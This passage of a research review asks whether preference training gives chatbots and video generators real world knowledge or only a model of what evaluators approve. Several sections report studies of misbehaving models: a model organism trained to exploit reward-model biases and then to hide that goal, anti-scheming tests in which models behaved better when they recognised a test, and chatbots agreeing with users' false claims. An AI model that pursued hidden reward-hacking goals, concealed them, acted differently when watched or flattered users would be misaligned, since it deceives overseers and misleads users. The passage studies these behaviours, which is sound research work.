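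The signs match much better, but a distance is never negative, so the probe learned which words were negative from minus signs the researchers added to its training data. A base model trained on many film reviews probably already separates praise from criticism. Marks and colleagues compared their results with an untrained probe. That comparison doesn't show what a trained probe would find in the same model before RLHF.

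The same problem affects their most accurate probes. The researchers used DPO to train some models to be helpful and harmless and others to be toxic. Probes could tell rewarded text from unrewarded text at least 99.8% of the time in both groups. But toxic text was rewarded in only one group, and the researchers reversed the probes' labels to match. A probe that detected only toxicity, and nothing about approval, would have done equally well in both groups.

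The researchers also removed features that GPT-4 had judged relevant to writing positive reviews. The average reward fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and didn't change in the third. Some of these features therefore helped those two models earn reward. But a model needs to represent positive language to write positive reviews, whether or not it represents anyone's approval.

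### A model taught what reward models like

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a model that Anthropic researchers built with much more explicit information about evaluators. The model had a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in reward models, and four teams investigated it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues describe the original model and rebuild it from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

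Llama was first trained to predict invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models. According to these documents, for example, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes these claims as false. At this stage the model learned about evaluators as a base model learns about anything else, by predicting text.

In the replication, the researchers then used DPO to train the model to prefer answers that exploited more of the biases. The original researchers had used example answers and reinforcement learning. The replication held out five biases by removing every training example in which any of them applied. After DPO, the model exploited these biases more often too. It had never been rewarded for doing so, so it must have used information from the documents. A copy trained only to imitate high-reward answers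 generalized less well.

This result fits the two-source view, except that the knowledge is about evaluators. Text prediction supplied the information, and preference training made the model act on it. But the model may have learned to do whatever those documents describe, without representing this as a way to please a reward model.

Sheshadri and colleagues examined the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature became active when the model did things that reward models supposedly prefer: adding a country's population in brackets, using unnecessary decimal places, recommending films or encouraging people to vote. The feature also responded to the documents about the biases. In the original Llama, it had responded mostly to technical text, including text about chemistry and machine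 learning.

This suggests that the model had connected the behaviours with what it had read about reward models. The researchers didn't report changing the feature to see whether the behaviours stopped, so the result doesn't show that the model used the feature. A feature for "things mentioned in those documents" could have produced the same pattern.

Further training taught the model to hide its goal. Automated questioning then produced almost no confessions, but the feature was still active when the model exploited a bias. *Diff Mining* also found traces of the hidden goal in the original experiment's model by comparing the model's scores for possible next words before and after fine-tuning. The words most associated with the goal included "chocolate", "AI" and "Kotlin", a programming language that featured in one of the biases. These words show what the training was about, but a model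 that had only read the documents might also give them higher scores.

The experiment shows that a model can apply what it has read about evaluators to cases it was never rewarded for. The researchers planted both the information and the tendency to act on it, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary preference training produces this tendency. Pre-training data normally includes descriptions of RLHF and its flaws, so other models may have similar information without using it this way.

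### What chatbots infer about users

Chatbots also have information about the people they talk to. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, estimated a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal state of an open chatbot. They displayed these estimates during the conversation and let users change them, which changed the chatbot's behaviour.

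Information about the user could help a chatbot predict what that user will like, even though the user may not be one of the people whose judgements trained it. The same information would also help a base model predict text, because a teenager and a retired teacher write differently. So finding a representation of the user in a chatbot doesn't show that preference training created it.

Chatbots may use little of this information when a user is wrong. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models multiple-choice questions along with a user's wrong answer. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert changed a model's rate of agreement by no more than 4.4%.

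If the models had treated the user's opinion as evidence about the right answer, they should have given more weight to an expert's opinion than to a beginner's. They didn't, which suggests that they weren't deferring to someone who might know better. This result is compatible with an attempt to please the user, since beginners and experts may both like agreement, and with a simple habit of agreeing.

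The wording mattered more. Models agreed with a belief 13.6% more often on average when the user wrote "I believe" than when the prompt attributed it to someone else. The approval-only view predicts a difference in this direction, because only the user is there to please. But the effect appeared in all seven models, including the base models OPT and Pythia, which had no preference training. They may have learned from human conversations that people are less willing to contradict a listener than someone who is absent.

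Wang and colleagues conclude that the models don't represent expertise internally, because the average activations for beginners, intermediates and experts were very similar. Their comparison doesn't support a claim this strong. Prompts with almost the same wording can have similar average activations and still differ in a way that a probe could detect. The models may also represent expertise without it affecting their answers.

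### Does a chatbot register that the user is wrong?

Pandey (2026) argues in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* that when chatbots agree with a user's false claim, they have the information that it is false. The evidence comes from twelve open models ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

Pandey studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in a text. In one task, a user stated a right or wrong belief about a trivia question. In the other, the model received a true or false statement about different facts, with no user's opinion. For each task, Pandey ranked the heads by how much their output changed between the true and false cases. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same in both tasks, depending on the model.

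Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised its rate of agreement with false beliefs from 28% to 81%. Its accuracy in judging isolated statements hardly changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads therefore seem to help the model resist a mistaken user, but it must be able to judge statements without them. Qwen3 8B also kept its accuracy when Pandey silenced its shared heads, but that accuracy was only 50%, the same as guessing on a balanced true-or-false test. This result is therefore little evidence that Qwen3 8B can judge statements without those heads.

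The overlap probably begins before preference training. In a small Qwen base model, seven of the top 15 heads were the same for both tasks, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. Meta's later training also changed behaviour much more than it changed the overlap. Llama 3.1 70B agreed with false beliefs 39% of the time, and Llama 3.3 70B, built from the same base model, did so 3.5% of the time. The number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51.

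Meta may have changed many parts of its training, so Pandey also ran a controlled test. He used DPO on 1,000 pairs of answers to make two chatbots less sycophantic. Agreement with false beliefs fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral 7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma 2 2B. A probe trained to tell when a user was wrong still detected false statements about as well as before DPO. Preference training can therefore change whether a model corrects people while barely changing its information about whether they are right.

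This is evidence against the idea that a sycophantic chatbot has only an estimate of what the user believes, because a chatbot with only that estimate wouldn't have a signal that separates mistaken users from correct ones. As with other truth probes, the signal might still track informed opinion instead of truth. It also doesn't seem to be a general sign of disagreement. When Pandey compared agreement and disagreement on contested opinions, many of the same heads were important, but their output pointed in an almost unrelated direction.

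### Separating agreement from knowledge

Other experiments find less overlap between truth and sycophancy, partly because they compare different things. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied two small chatbots that sometimes gave up a correct answer when a user doubted it. They trained probes to distinguish conversations where the chatbot gave in from those where it didn't. About a third of the attention heads most informative for this task were also among the most informative for truth, and the directions for truth and for giving in were weakly opposed on average.

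Pandey compared right and wrong users, while Genadi and colleagues compared replies in which the model gave in with replies in which it kept its answer. A model could detect a mistake with some heads while another mechanism affects whether it corrects the mistake. The results of adjusting the activations fit this explanation. Moving them along a truth direction made Gemma 3 4B's answers more accurate but didn't reduce how often it gave up a correct one. Moving them away from the sycophancy direction reduced that rate from 40.7% to 34.4%.

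The same adjustment reduced the rate from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama 3.2 3B. Adjustments in random directions lowered it too, to 42.7%, so some of the improvement may have come from disturbing the model in any direction. The heads attended most to the user's objection and the model's own apology, so the probes may have partly detected apologetic wording.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the correct answer may never become the leading one. They applied Llama 3.1 8B's final output step to its earlier layers to see which answer each layer favoured. Without an opinion in the prompt, the model began to favour the right answer around layers 16 to 19 of 32. When the user gave a wrong answer, the model moved towards that answer instead and never strongly favoured the right one. This is compatible with Pandey's result, because a model could contain a signal that the user's claim is wrong without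 favouring the right answer.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared a model's agreement with users' true claims and its agreement with their false ones, such as that 18 minus 12 is 5. They used only questions that the model answered correctly when no user gave an opinion. The directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers of Qwen3 30B but almost unrelated by layer 25. The researchers could make the model agree with false claims more often with little effect on its agreement with true ones or its flattery of users.

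A single internal habit of agreeing would not explain this separation. A single state for "what this person wants to hear" would not explain it either, since flattery and false agreement would then probably change together. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, also report that probes could perfectly separate three proposed forms of sycophancy from layer 14 onwards, whereas a classifier that saw only the text got 57.8% right. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) finds that agreement about facts and agreement about opinions have similar representations in Gemma 3 12B but more distinct ones in Llama 3.1 8B. These results count only against a single, general representation of what people like, because a model could still have many narrower ones.

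### Did later training move truth and sycophancy apart?

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared base models with their chat versions. They trained probes on several kinds of truth, including facts about the world, logic and fiction. They then tested the probes on pairs of answers, one that a model had changed to match a user's belief and one that it hadn't changed. Probes on the base versions of Llama 8B and 70B gave the unchanged answer the higher truth score 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes on the chat versions did so 59% of the time for 8B and 62% for 70B.

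Later training therefore seems to have made sycophantic answers less like other false statements inside these models. It didn't remove the information, because a single probe trained on every kind of statement, including sycophantic ones, worked well on each. The comparison covers all later training, so instruction tuning could also have caused the change.

Ying and colleagues also tested whether a probe would follow truth or what the user expected. They told a chatbot to pretend to be dishonest, which made false statements the expected ones, and trained a probe to score expected statements higher. They then tested it on ordinary statements, where true ones are expected. A probe that detected expectation should have scored the true statements higher, but this one did so in only 28% of pairs, so it had apparently learned to detect falsehood. The model's activations therefore carried information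 about literal truth even when the user had asked it to lie. An instruction to lie is an unusual expectation, though, and the result may not apply to a parent who sincerely believes in the wrong remedy.

When the researchers adjusted Llama 8B's activations along directions specific to one kind of truth, its preference for correct answers usually increased slightly. Adjusting them along the general direction slightly reduced that preference. The general direction might be useful for detecting falsehoods without the model relying on it to answer questions.

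### Recognizing a test

Some models can recognize that they are being tested. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes tests, run with OpenAI, for whether models secretly pursue goals that their developers don't want. In September 2025, the two organizations reported on a training method meant to reduce this behaviour. OpenAI found that the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in its o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Both organizations warned that the models' ability to recognize tests made the results harder to interpret.

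A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test is using information about the evaluation. But it can recognize a test without estimating what a particular evaluator would approve of. These models also learned from more than human preferences. The method taught them to read and reason about written rules before acting, and they could have learned what tests look like from pre-training text. Their awareness of tests is therefore weak evidence about the effect of training on human preferences.

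### Evaluators are part of the world

A parent is part of the world, so an internal state that tracks what the parent believes about nosebleeds can be a world representation in the same sense as Othello-GPT's representation of the board. The approval-only view therefore can't mean that preference training adds no representation of the world. It is more plausible as the claim that whatever the training adds is about people, not the subjects they ask about.

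Information about what evaluators believe need not replace a model's information about the subject itself. Pandey's models internally represented a user's claim as false even when they agreed with it, so models seem to have both kinds of information about simple facts. Replacement is more likely when the base model knows little about the subject. If a model had almost no information about a rare disease, and its evaluators shared a false belief about the treatment, preference training could teach it their belief but not the right treatment.

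The two kinds of representation can also overlap, as in a model that predicts the verdicts of the nurse with the manual, or in the human simulator from the diamond vault example.

A chatbot can represent what a user believes without being sycophantic. To correct a parent who thinks tilting a child's head back is the right way to treat a nosebleed, a chatbot has to represent that belief. A sycophantic chatbot could use the same information to agree with the parent.

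## Do image and video generators learn physics from human ratings, or only what looks right?

With video, researchers can measure the gap between what viewers approve of and what would really happen. Viewers may like a clip in which a ball falls too slowly, but anyone can film a real ball falling and compare the two. Still images show no motion, so most of the evidence is about video.

### How comparisons tune a generator

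Most image and video generators are diffusion models. In pre-training, developers add random noise to real pictures or clips and train a network to predict the noise, usually with a description of the scene as a guide. To make a new clip, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

DPO needs to know how probable each output is, which is hard to calculate for a diffusion model because it depends on the whole series of denoising steps. Diffusion-DPO, which the textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) presents as the extension of DPO to these models, works with one step at a time. Developers add noise to the preferred clip and the rejected clip, and measure how much better the model in training predicts the noise than the starting model did. If $\Delta_w$ is the improvement on the preferred clip and $\Delta_l$ the improvement on the rejected one, training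 minimizes

$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\frac{\beta}{2}(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\right)}$$

The model therefore gets better at producing clips like the preferred one, relative to clips like the rejected one. Ideally, training reweights the starting model's outputs in the same way as it does for a chatbot.

For *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues collected 182,000 comparisons of clips from 12 generators. Professional annotators judged which clip had better visual quality, which had better motion and which matched the prompt better. Only one of the six considerations in their guidelines for motion quality was that movement should follow physical laws. The others included smoothness, beauty and whether enough was moving, so annotators could prefer a graceful clip to a physically correct one.

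The reward model that Liu and colleagues fitted to these judgements had less information than the annotators, because it received only two frames per second. A ball dropped from one metre lands in about 0.45 seconds, so its whole fall can take place between two frames.

The researchers used this reward model to relabel their pairs, then trained a billion-parameter generator on them. On one set of prompts, the reward model scored the tuned generator's motion higher than the original's 81% of the time. On VBench, a general test of video quality and match to the prompt, the total score rose only from 83.2 to 83.4. Another version of the training, whose drift penalty faded at high noise levels, won 91% of the motion comparisons. But its clips had visible flaws, and it beat the original on matching the prompt only 28% of the time. Liu and colleagues didn't test physics separately, so their results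 don't show whether objects moved more correctly in either version's clips.

### Filmed experiments

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) introduced such a test, called Physics-IQ, in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* They filmed 66 experiments from three angles. In one, a rubber duck stands in the middle of a row of dominoes that is about to fall. A generator gets the first three seconds, or only the last frame of those three seconds, and has to continue the clip for five seconds. Most generators also get a description of the scene, which leaves out what happens next. Leaving that out matters because a generator might make an apple fall only because the prompt says it does, as *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out.

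Software then compares where, when and how much things move in the generated clip and the real one, and how far their pixels differ. The researchers filmed every experiment twice and scaled the scores so that a second real take would get 100.

They also measured realism by showing Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that can process video, a real clip and a generated one and asking which was generated. A result near 50% means Gemini could hardly tell them apart.

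| Generator | Gemini spots the generated clip | Physics-IQ score |
|---|---|---|
| Sora | 55.6% | 10.0 |
| Runway Gen 3 | 74.8% | 22.8 |
| VideoPoet, given several frames | 77.3% | 29.5 |
| Lumiere, given several frames | 86.9% | 23.0 |

VideoPoet had the best physics score of the eight systems tested. OpenAI's Sora had the worst, although its clips looked by far the most realistic. Realism and physics scores had a correlation of −0.46, but with so few systems this could easily be chance (p = 0.249). Motamed and colleagues concluded that realistic video doesn't imply an understanding of physics.

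Sora's low physics score exaggerates the gap between realism and physical accuracy, because Sora often cut to a new shot when the prompt asked for a fixed camera, and the scoring penalizes this heavily. A model judged realism, and its explanations were often wrong, so human viewers might have ranked the generators differently. The study also didn't compare generators before and after preference training, so it can't show that human ratings caused the gap. It does suggest that rewarding realism alone would be an unreliable way to teach physics.

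Newer generators do somewhat better. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) tested six of them, giving each a single starting frame. With the original prompts and scoring, Wan 2.2 scored highest at 35.4, compared with 22.8 for Runway, the best single-frame result in the 2025 study.

Rädsch and colleagues also found that 69 of the test's 198 prompts were unclear and that 59 of the reference clips contained movement unrelated to the experiment. After they corrected these faults and changed the scoring, scores ranged from 25.3 for P-Video to 34.8 for xAI's Grok Imagine. Sora 2 scored 26.5 with the improved prompts but only 15.7 with the old ones, largely because the old prompts let its camera move. A single Sora 2 run from October 2025 had scored 40.6 even with the old prompts, and the researchers found that the model had become notably worse by April 2026. A generator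 can also lose points for an outcome that is physically possible but differs from the filmed one. These problems make small differences in score hard to interpret, but they probably don't explain why every generator is so far below 100.

### Outside the training range

Some of the difficulty video generators have with physics arises before anyone rates a clip. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained small diffusion models from scratch on simulated videos of moving balls. In the simplest task, the model saw the first three frames of a ball moving at constant speed and had to continue the clip. A model with 310 million parameters, trained on three million videos, had an average speed error of 0.012 when the ball's speed and size were within the training range, close to the 0.010 error that the researchers' measuring software got on the correct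 videos. When speed and size were outside that range, the error was 0.427, and neither more data nor larger models reliably reduced it.

The models seemed to copy the most similar training example. When Kang and colleagues trained a model on fast balls moving in both directions, it sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction, apparently because a fast ball going the other way was the closest match. The models did much better with familiar objects in new combinations. The share of clips that looked physically wrong fell from 67% to 10% when training covered 60 combinations instead of six.

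Evaluators can only reward motion they are shown. These results therefore suggest that ratings could help a generator that gets a third of its clips right, but would do little for one that almost never produces the right motion, as with the unfamiliar speeds.

Evaluators may also fail to notice the error. *ACWM-Phys* (2026) tested newer models that predict the result of an action, such as pouring water. When there was much more or less water than in training, the clips tended to look plausible but end with the wrong fill level. A viewer would have to estimate volumes to catch this.

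A video generator may represent more physics than its clips show. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that probes found physical structure inside video diffusion models trained without a physics objective. As with Othello-GPT, a probe alone can't show that the model uses this information. If the model has the information but it rarely affects the clips, preference training might increase its effect, as the two-source view would predict.

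### When people rate the physics itself

Developers can also ask people directly whether a clip obeys physical laws. *VideoPhy* (2024) collected these ratings and used them to train an automatic evaluator, VideoCon-Physics. A follow-up paper, *VideoPhy-2* (2025), also labels which laws a clip breaks, and reports that generators still often fail to follow both the prompt and physical common sense.

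In *WorldModelBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025), 65 people rated clips from 14 generators. They marked whether each clip contained each of five kinds of physical violation, and rated its quality and whether it followed the instructions. When the researchers converted the total scores into comparisons between clips, raters agreed 70% of the time. The table compares the generators with the highest and lowest totals.

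| Percentage of clips without this violation | Kling | OpenSora, image-to-video |
|---|---|---|
| Objects move without a force | 93% | 90% |
| Objects change shape or size oddly | 88% | 25% |
| Liquids flow unnaturally | 96% | 92% |
| Objects pass through each other | 89% | 60% |
| Objects defy gravity, for example by floating | 93% | 94% |

Raters saw large differences between the two generators in whether objects kept their shape and stayed solid, but almost none in gravity. The weaker generator may handle gravity as well as the stronger one, or raters may have missed subtler errors, such as a ball falling at the wrong speed, because they were looking for obvious failures like floating. If gravity in a clip were 10% too weak, a ball dropped from one metre would land about 0.024 seconds late, which is less than one frame at 30 frames per second. Few viewers would notice, so training on their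 choices would do almost nothing to correct the error.

Evaluators can also share a false expectation about how things move. For example, a package dropped from a plane keeps moving forward as it falls. If most evaluators expected it to drop straight down, their ratings would train the generator to show it falling that way.

By 2026, generators had almost reached the top of this scale. The *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026) gives Sora 2 a score of 4.84 out of 5 for physics on WorldModelBench, but Sora 2 got only 26.5 out of 100 on the corrected Physics-IQ. Both results could be right, because a clip can avoid all five kinds of violation and still not show what would have happened. A clip can also avoid violations by showing very little movement. In the same report, Kling 2.6 has a perfect 5.00 for physics but only 1.59 out of 3 for following instructions, the lowest of the five general-purpose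 generators listed.

### Training on judgements of physics

Li and colleagues trained a model to predict their human ratings, then trained a generator to score well with it. They report that this noticeably improved the generator's ability to model the world. But they define that ability by the same criteria people used in the ratings, so the improvement is not independent evidence of better physics.

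Automatic judges can also fail on new kinds of video. *WorldPhy* (2026) compared several of them with human labels of whether robot videos showed what the instructions asked for. The correlation with those labels was only 0.14 for the WorldModelBench judge and −0.11 for VideoCon-Physics. The labels were about instructions, so the judges might do better on physics. But a generator trained on their scores could learn from errors that no person would make.

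The judge's ability to detect physical errors matters too. *PhyDetEx* (2025) compares two judges for choosing DPO pairs, a general model that can process video and the same model after training to detect physically implausible clips. Pairs from the trained judge raised the generator's scores for physical common sense. For example, a tyre that had spun in place on a slope now rolled down it. Pairs from the untrained judge improved the match to the prompt but lowered the physics scores. The training method was the same, so the difference came from what each judge could detect. However, these scores also measure plausibility and don't show whether the tyre rolled at the right speed.

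Other researchers have replaced the evaluator's ratings with real footage. In *PhyGDPO* (2025), the preferred clip in each comparison is always a real video, because real video always has correct physics. VideoCon-Physics only helps focus the training on difficult cases. *RDPO* (2025) builds its pairs without human raters, by adding noise to a real video and having the generator remove it. The resulting clip keeps some of the real motion, and RDPO trains the generator to favour such clips over ones it makes from pure noise. Both methods use the format of preference training, but the generator learns about motion mainly from real footage.

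*PISA Experiments* (2025) provides the best evidence among these studies of improvement beyond ratings. It first trained a video model on simulated clips of objects falling and colliding, then used reward modelling. The model improved on tests with both real and simulated falling objects, though more on the simulated ones. The simulator supplied correct examples of falling, so this result doesn't show that human approval can teach physics.

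So far, training on people's judgements of physics has improved scores that are also based on such judgements. None of these studies shows that this training makes a generator's clips match filmed experiments more closely. It might do so by correcting obvious errors, since clips in which balls no longer pass through tables should be closer to what really happens.

### Where the comparison with chatbots fails

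A chatbot can learn false medical advice from web text, but a video generator can copy physical errors only from cartoons, special effects and editing tricks, because unedited footage never breaks physical laws. The generator's mistakes probably come more from generalizing badly, as Kang and colleagues' models did. Preference training can help a chatbot choose a true answer over a popular false one when its base model has learned both, but a video generator may not have learned a correct version to choose.

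People rating a video can see a cup sink through a table, but people rating first-aid advice can't see whether it works. A video generator could therefore learn a good deal from ratings about whether objects can pass through each other, even if the raters know no physics. It would learn much less about exact speeds or volumes, which viewers can't judge by eye.

Generated clips usually aren't factual claims. If someone asks for a cartoon character who runs off a cliff and hangs in the air, a generator that produces this has made no mistake, whereas a chatbot that agrees with a parent's wrong remedy has told the parent something false. A low physics score may therefore mean that a generator can't predict realistic motion, or that its training favoured a style in which realistic motion doesn't matter.

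## Which experiments could separate the views?

The views predict the same behaviour for most finished chatbots. All of them allow for a chatbot that has information about how to treat a nosebleed correctly and sometimes tells users what they want to hear. Their predictions differ when evaluators approve of something false, or when the model can't have learned the relevant fact in pre-training.

The approval-only view predicts that whatever preference training adds will help a model predict approval but won't guide it in tasks where nobody's approval matters. The world-representation view predicts that well-informed evaluators can teach a model about the subject itself, and that the model will use this knowledge in such tasks. The two-source view predicts that the model will do well in those tasks only if pre-training supplied the knowledge. The approval-only and two-source views can both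 be right, so the main aim is to test each of them against the world-representation view.

Researchers could train copies of one base model on different rewards, or train a network only on preferences. They could also change how a prompt describes the evaluator, or alter a model's internal representations of truth and of the evaluator's beliefs. Published experiments cover parts of these designs. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) gives networks extra training in tracking the state of a cube puzzle before reinforcement learning. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, vary who will see a chatbot's answer.

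| Design | What varies | What researchers measure | Approval-only prediction | World-representation prediction | Two-source prediction | Nearest existing result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Three rewards | Source of the reward for one base model | Answers, probes, interventions, new tasks that need the fact | New knowledge helps only with winning approval | Informed approval also improves the new tasks | New tasks go well only if pre-training covered the fact | Wen and colleagues: a correct reward raised accuracy, stand-in rewards barely did |
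| 2. Preferences only | Evaluators' picture of a game board | Which board the network represents and uses | The board evaluators believe in | The true board, if evaluators are mostly right | No board, or a poor one | *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*: reinforcement learning, but after pre-training |
| 3. Described evaluator | What the model takes its evaluator to want | Answers and internal truth readings | Answers move, and so do states that training added | Truth readings stay put and mostly decide the answers | Answers may move, but the base model's truth readings stay put | Shapira and colleagues: a new audience barely changed answers |
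| 4. Two directions | Which internal direction researchers alter | Answers, before and after preference training | Training increases the effect of the evaluator direction | Training increases the effect of the truth direction | Both exist in the base model, and training changes their balance | Genadi and colleagues: truth and giving in respond to different edits |

### One base model under three rewards

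An experiment first needs a set of facts that the base model can't have learned. Researchers could write a game with 1,000 invented herbs, in which herbs with red sap stop a nosebleed unless their leaves are waxy. Suppose 400 herbs have red sap and ordinary leaves, 100 have red sap and waxy leaves, and 500 have no red sap. Players describe a herb and ask the chatbot whether to use it.

An "outcome copy" of the base model earns reward when its advice turns out to be right in the game. An "informed copy" learns from evaluators who have read an accurate handbook. A "misinformed copy" learns from evaluators whose handbook leaves out the exception for waxy leaves, so they approve of 100 herbs that don't work. Training on comparisons can teach a rule this simple, even though each comparison carries little information.

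Every view predicts that each copy's advice will follow its reward, so the researchers add a task that earned no reward in training. Each copy must forecast whether a character will stop bleeding after using a herb. The table shows invented results for the 100 herbs with red sap and waxy leaves, given as the number of correct replies out of 100.

| Copy | Correct advice | Correct forecasts if the approval-only view is right | Correct forecasts if the world-representation view is right |
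|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 95 | 90 | 90 |
| Informed | 95 | 50 | 85 |
| Misinformed | 5 | 50 | 15 |

If the informed copy has learned only which herbs its evaluators like, it has to guess when forecasting. If it has learned how the herbs work, it can use that knowledge in both tasks. For the misinformed copy, forecasts that repeat its evaluators' mistake would support the world-representation view better than guesses would, because they would suggest that the copy had taken the mistake for a fact about herbs.

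To test the two-source view, the researchers repeat the experiment with a base model that was also trained on accurate documents about the herbs. If the view is right, all three copies of this model should make good forecasts, even though the misinformed copy still gives bad advice. Copies of a model that wasn't trained on the documents should forecast at about chance. Familiar facts would spoil the experiment, because if the researchers used real nosebleed treatments, a good forecast by the informed copy could come from a web page in its training data.

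The informed copy could also reach a good forecast indirectly, by inferring from well-informed people's approval that a herb works. Its evaluators are right about every herb, so neither its advice nor its forecasts would reveal whether it does this. The researchers could show it reports of trials in which an approved herb failed, and add that the evaluators haven't seen them. Only an internal state representing whether the herb works should change in response. They could also edit the state that drives the advice. If the forecasts changed along with the advice, the copy would be using one state for both.

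All 100 herbs depend on the same exception, so a copy that misses it will get nearly all of them wrong. The result is closer to one observation than to 100, so the researchers would need to repeat the experiment with perhaps 20 different rules.

Researchers would also need a copy of the model trained on random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses such rewards to study what reinforcement learning can bring out of a model when the reward contains no information about correctness. If the forecasts of the copy trained on random rewards improved too, the evaluators' judgements couldn't explain the improvement.

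Wen and colleagues included a correct-reward condition that resembles the outcome copy, but they tested each model on the tasks it was trained for, not on new tasks that required the same facts.

### Can a probe find the truth when the answers are false?

The misinformed copy that has read accurate documents should contain the truth while giving false advice. To check this, researchers would need a probe that works in such a model. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models for testing such probes in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*.

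Researchers trained each model to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was "Bob". In addition problems, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, such as 23 + 41 = 74. In geography, he takes the largest city in a region for its capital. The researchers trained eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of questions, which gave 96 of these "quirky" models.

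A probe trained only on Alice's questions could learn to detect either the right answer or what the model is about to say, because the two are the same for Alice. Mallen and colleagues therefore applied the probes to Bob's questions, where the two differ, without training them on any of his answers.

A probe's score was how often it ranked a true statement above a false one. The lower reference score came from a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's contexts, and the upper one from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. The best method's score was 89% of the way from the lower reference to the upper. In a harder test, the probes were trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. The reference scores were 53% and 87%, and the best method scored 79%, about three quarters of the way up.

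Probes on the middle layers usually kept tracking the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's false output. The later layers still contained the truth, but the probe trained on Alice had picked up something else. A probe trained on the correct answers to Bob's questions could recover the truth from the final layer almost as well as for Alice.

Some of the prompts are about what Bob thinks, such as whether he thinks a city is the capital. A factually wrong answer can then be a correct report of Bob's belief. These models are therefore a useful example of a network that carries information about a fact while outputting someone's mistaken belief about it.

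But Mallen and colleagues trained the models on labelled answers, with no evaluator choosing between outputs. In Alice's contexts the labels were true, so the training may have kept the truth easy to read. The misinformed copy would have no such contexts, because its evaluators would reward the same mistake every time. More extensive training may also make probing harder. When the researchers updated all of a model's parameters instead of a small set of added ones, the best method's score on the harder test fell from 76% to 69% of the distance.

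Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, removed the explicit labels. They trained a model to give hints about a secret word that appeared in neither its training data nor its prompt, then recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its activations. They too knew what they were looking for, which makes success easier to recognize.

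*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) is closer to preference training because it studies models after reinforcement learning, though their rewards came from checking outcomes. Some of these models came to give the same verdict every time. A probe fitted before the training and left unchanged still gave evidence that they could tell the cases apart internally. The paper also cites a finding that reinforcement learning can rotate the direction a probe relies on without making the information harder to read.

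If that happened to the misinformed copy, an unchanged probe would fail even though the copy still had the information. Fitting a new probe avoids this problem, but the new probe needs labels and could learn the rule about waxy leaves from them. The researchers could check for this by fitting the same kind of probe to a base model that was never trained on the rule. If the probe does equally well there, it has learned the rule from the labels.

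*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows how an unchanged probe can mislead. In one condition, a model judged numbers under a rule that made the greater one always correct, so a probe could succeed by detecting the size of the numbers. When the rule changed, that probe failed at layers where a newly fitted one was perfect. The herb experiment would need similar checks, such as testing the probe on herbs with familiar features in combinations that its training data didn't include.

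### Does a model use what it knows on a new task?

The forecasts in the herb experiment test whether a model can apply its knowledge to something new. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows why success on the original task isn't enough. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but more than 99% of its moves are legal because columns rarely fill up.

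Their main experiment used taxi journeys in Manhattan. They turned a street map with 4,580 intersections into lists of directions, such as "north, north, east", and trained networks to predict the next turn. The networks' top choice was a legal turn nearly every time, and probes could read the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then compared pairs of routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. A network with an accurate map should allow the same next turns after both. In a second test, they compared routes that end in different places, which should allow different continuations. A network trained on the shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1 on the first test. A network trained on random journeys scored 0.50 on the first test, although it was nearly perfect on the second.

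The researchers reconstructed the map implied by the second network's directions. Its streets ran in impossible directions and crossed over one another. These faults affected navigation. The network trained on the shortest routes produced a valid journey 99% of the time, but only 69% when each turn had a 1% chance of a random detour, and 8% when that chance was 10%. The network trained on random journeys still succeeded 74% of the time when three quarters of its turns were detours.

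The scores depend partly on the threshold for counting a turn as allowed, which Vafa and colleagues set at a probability of at least 1%. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a different test, based on sequences chosen to expose errors, partly to avoid relying on such thresholds. But detours cause failures at any reasonable threshold, because that test checks whether the network reaches the destination by real streets.

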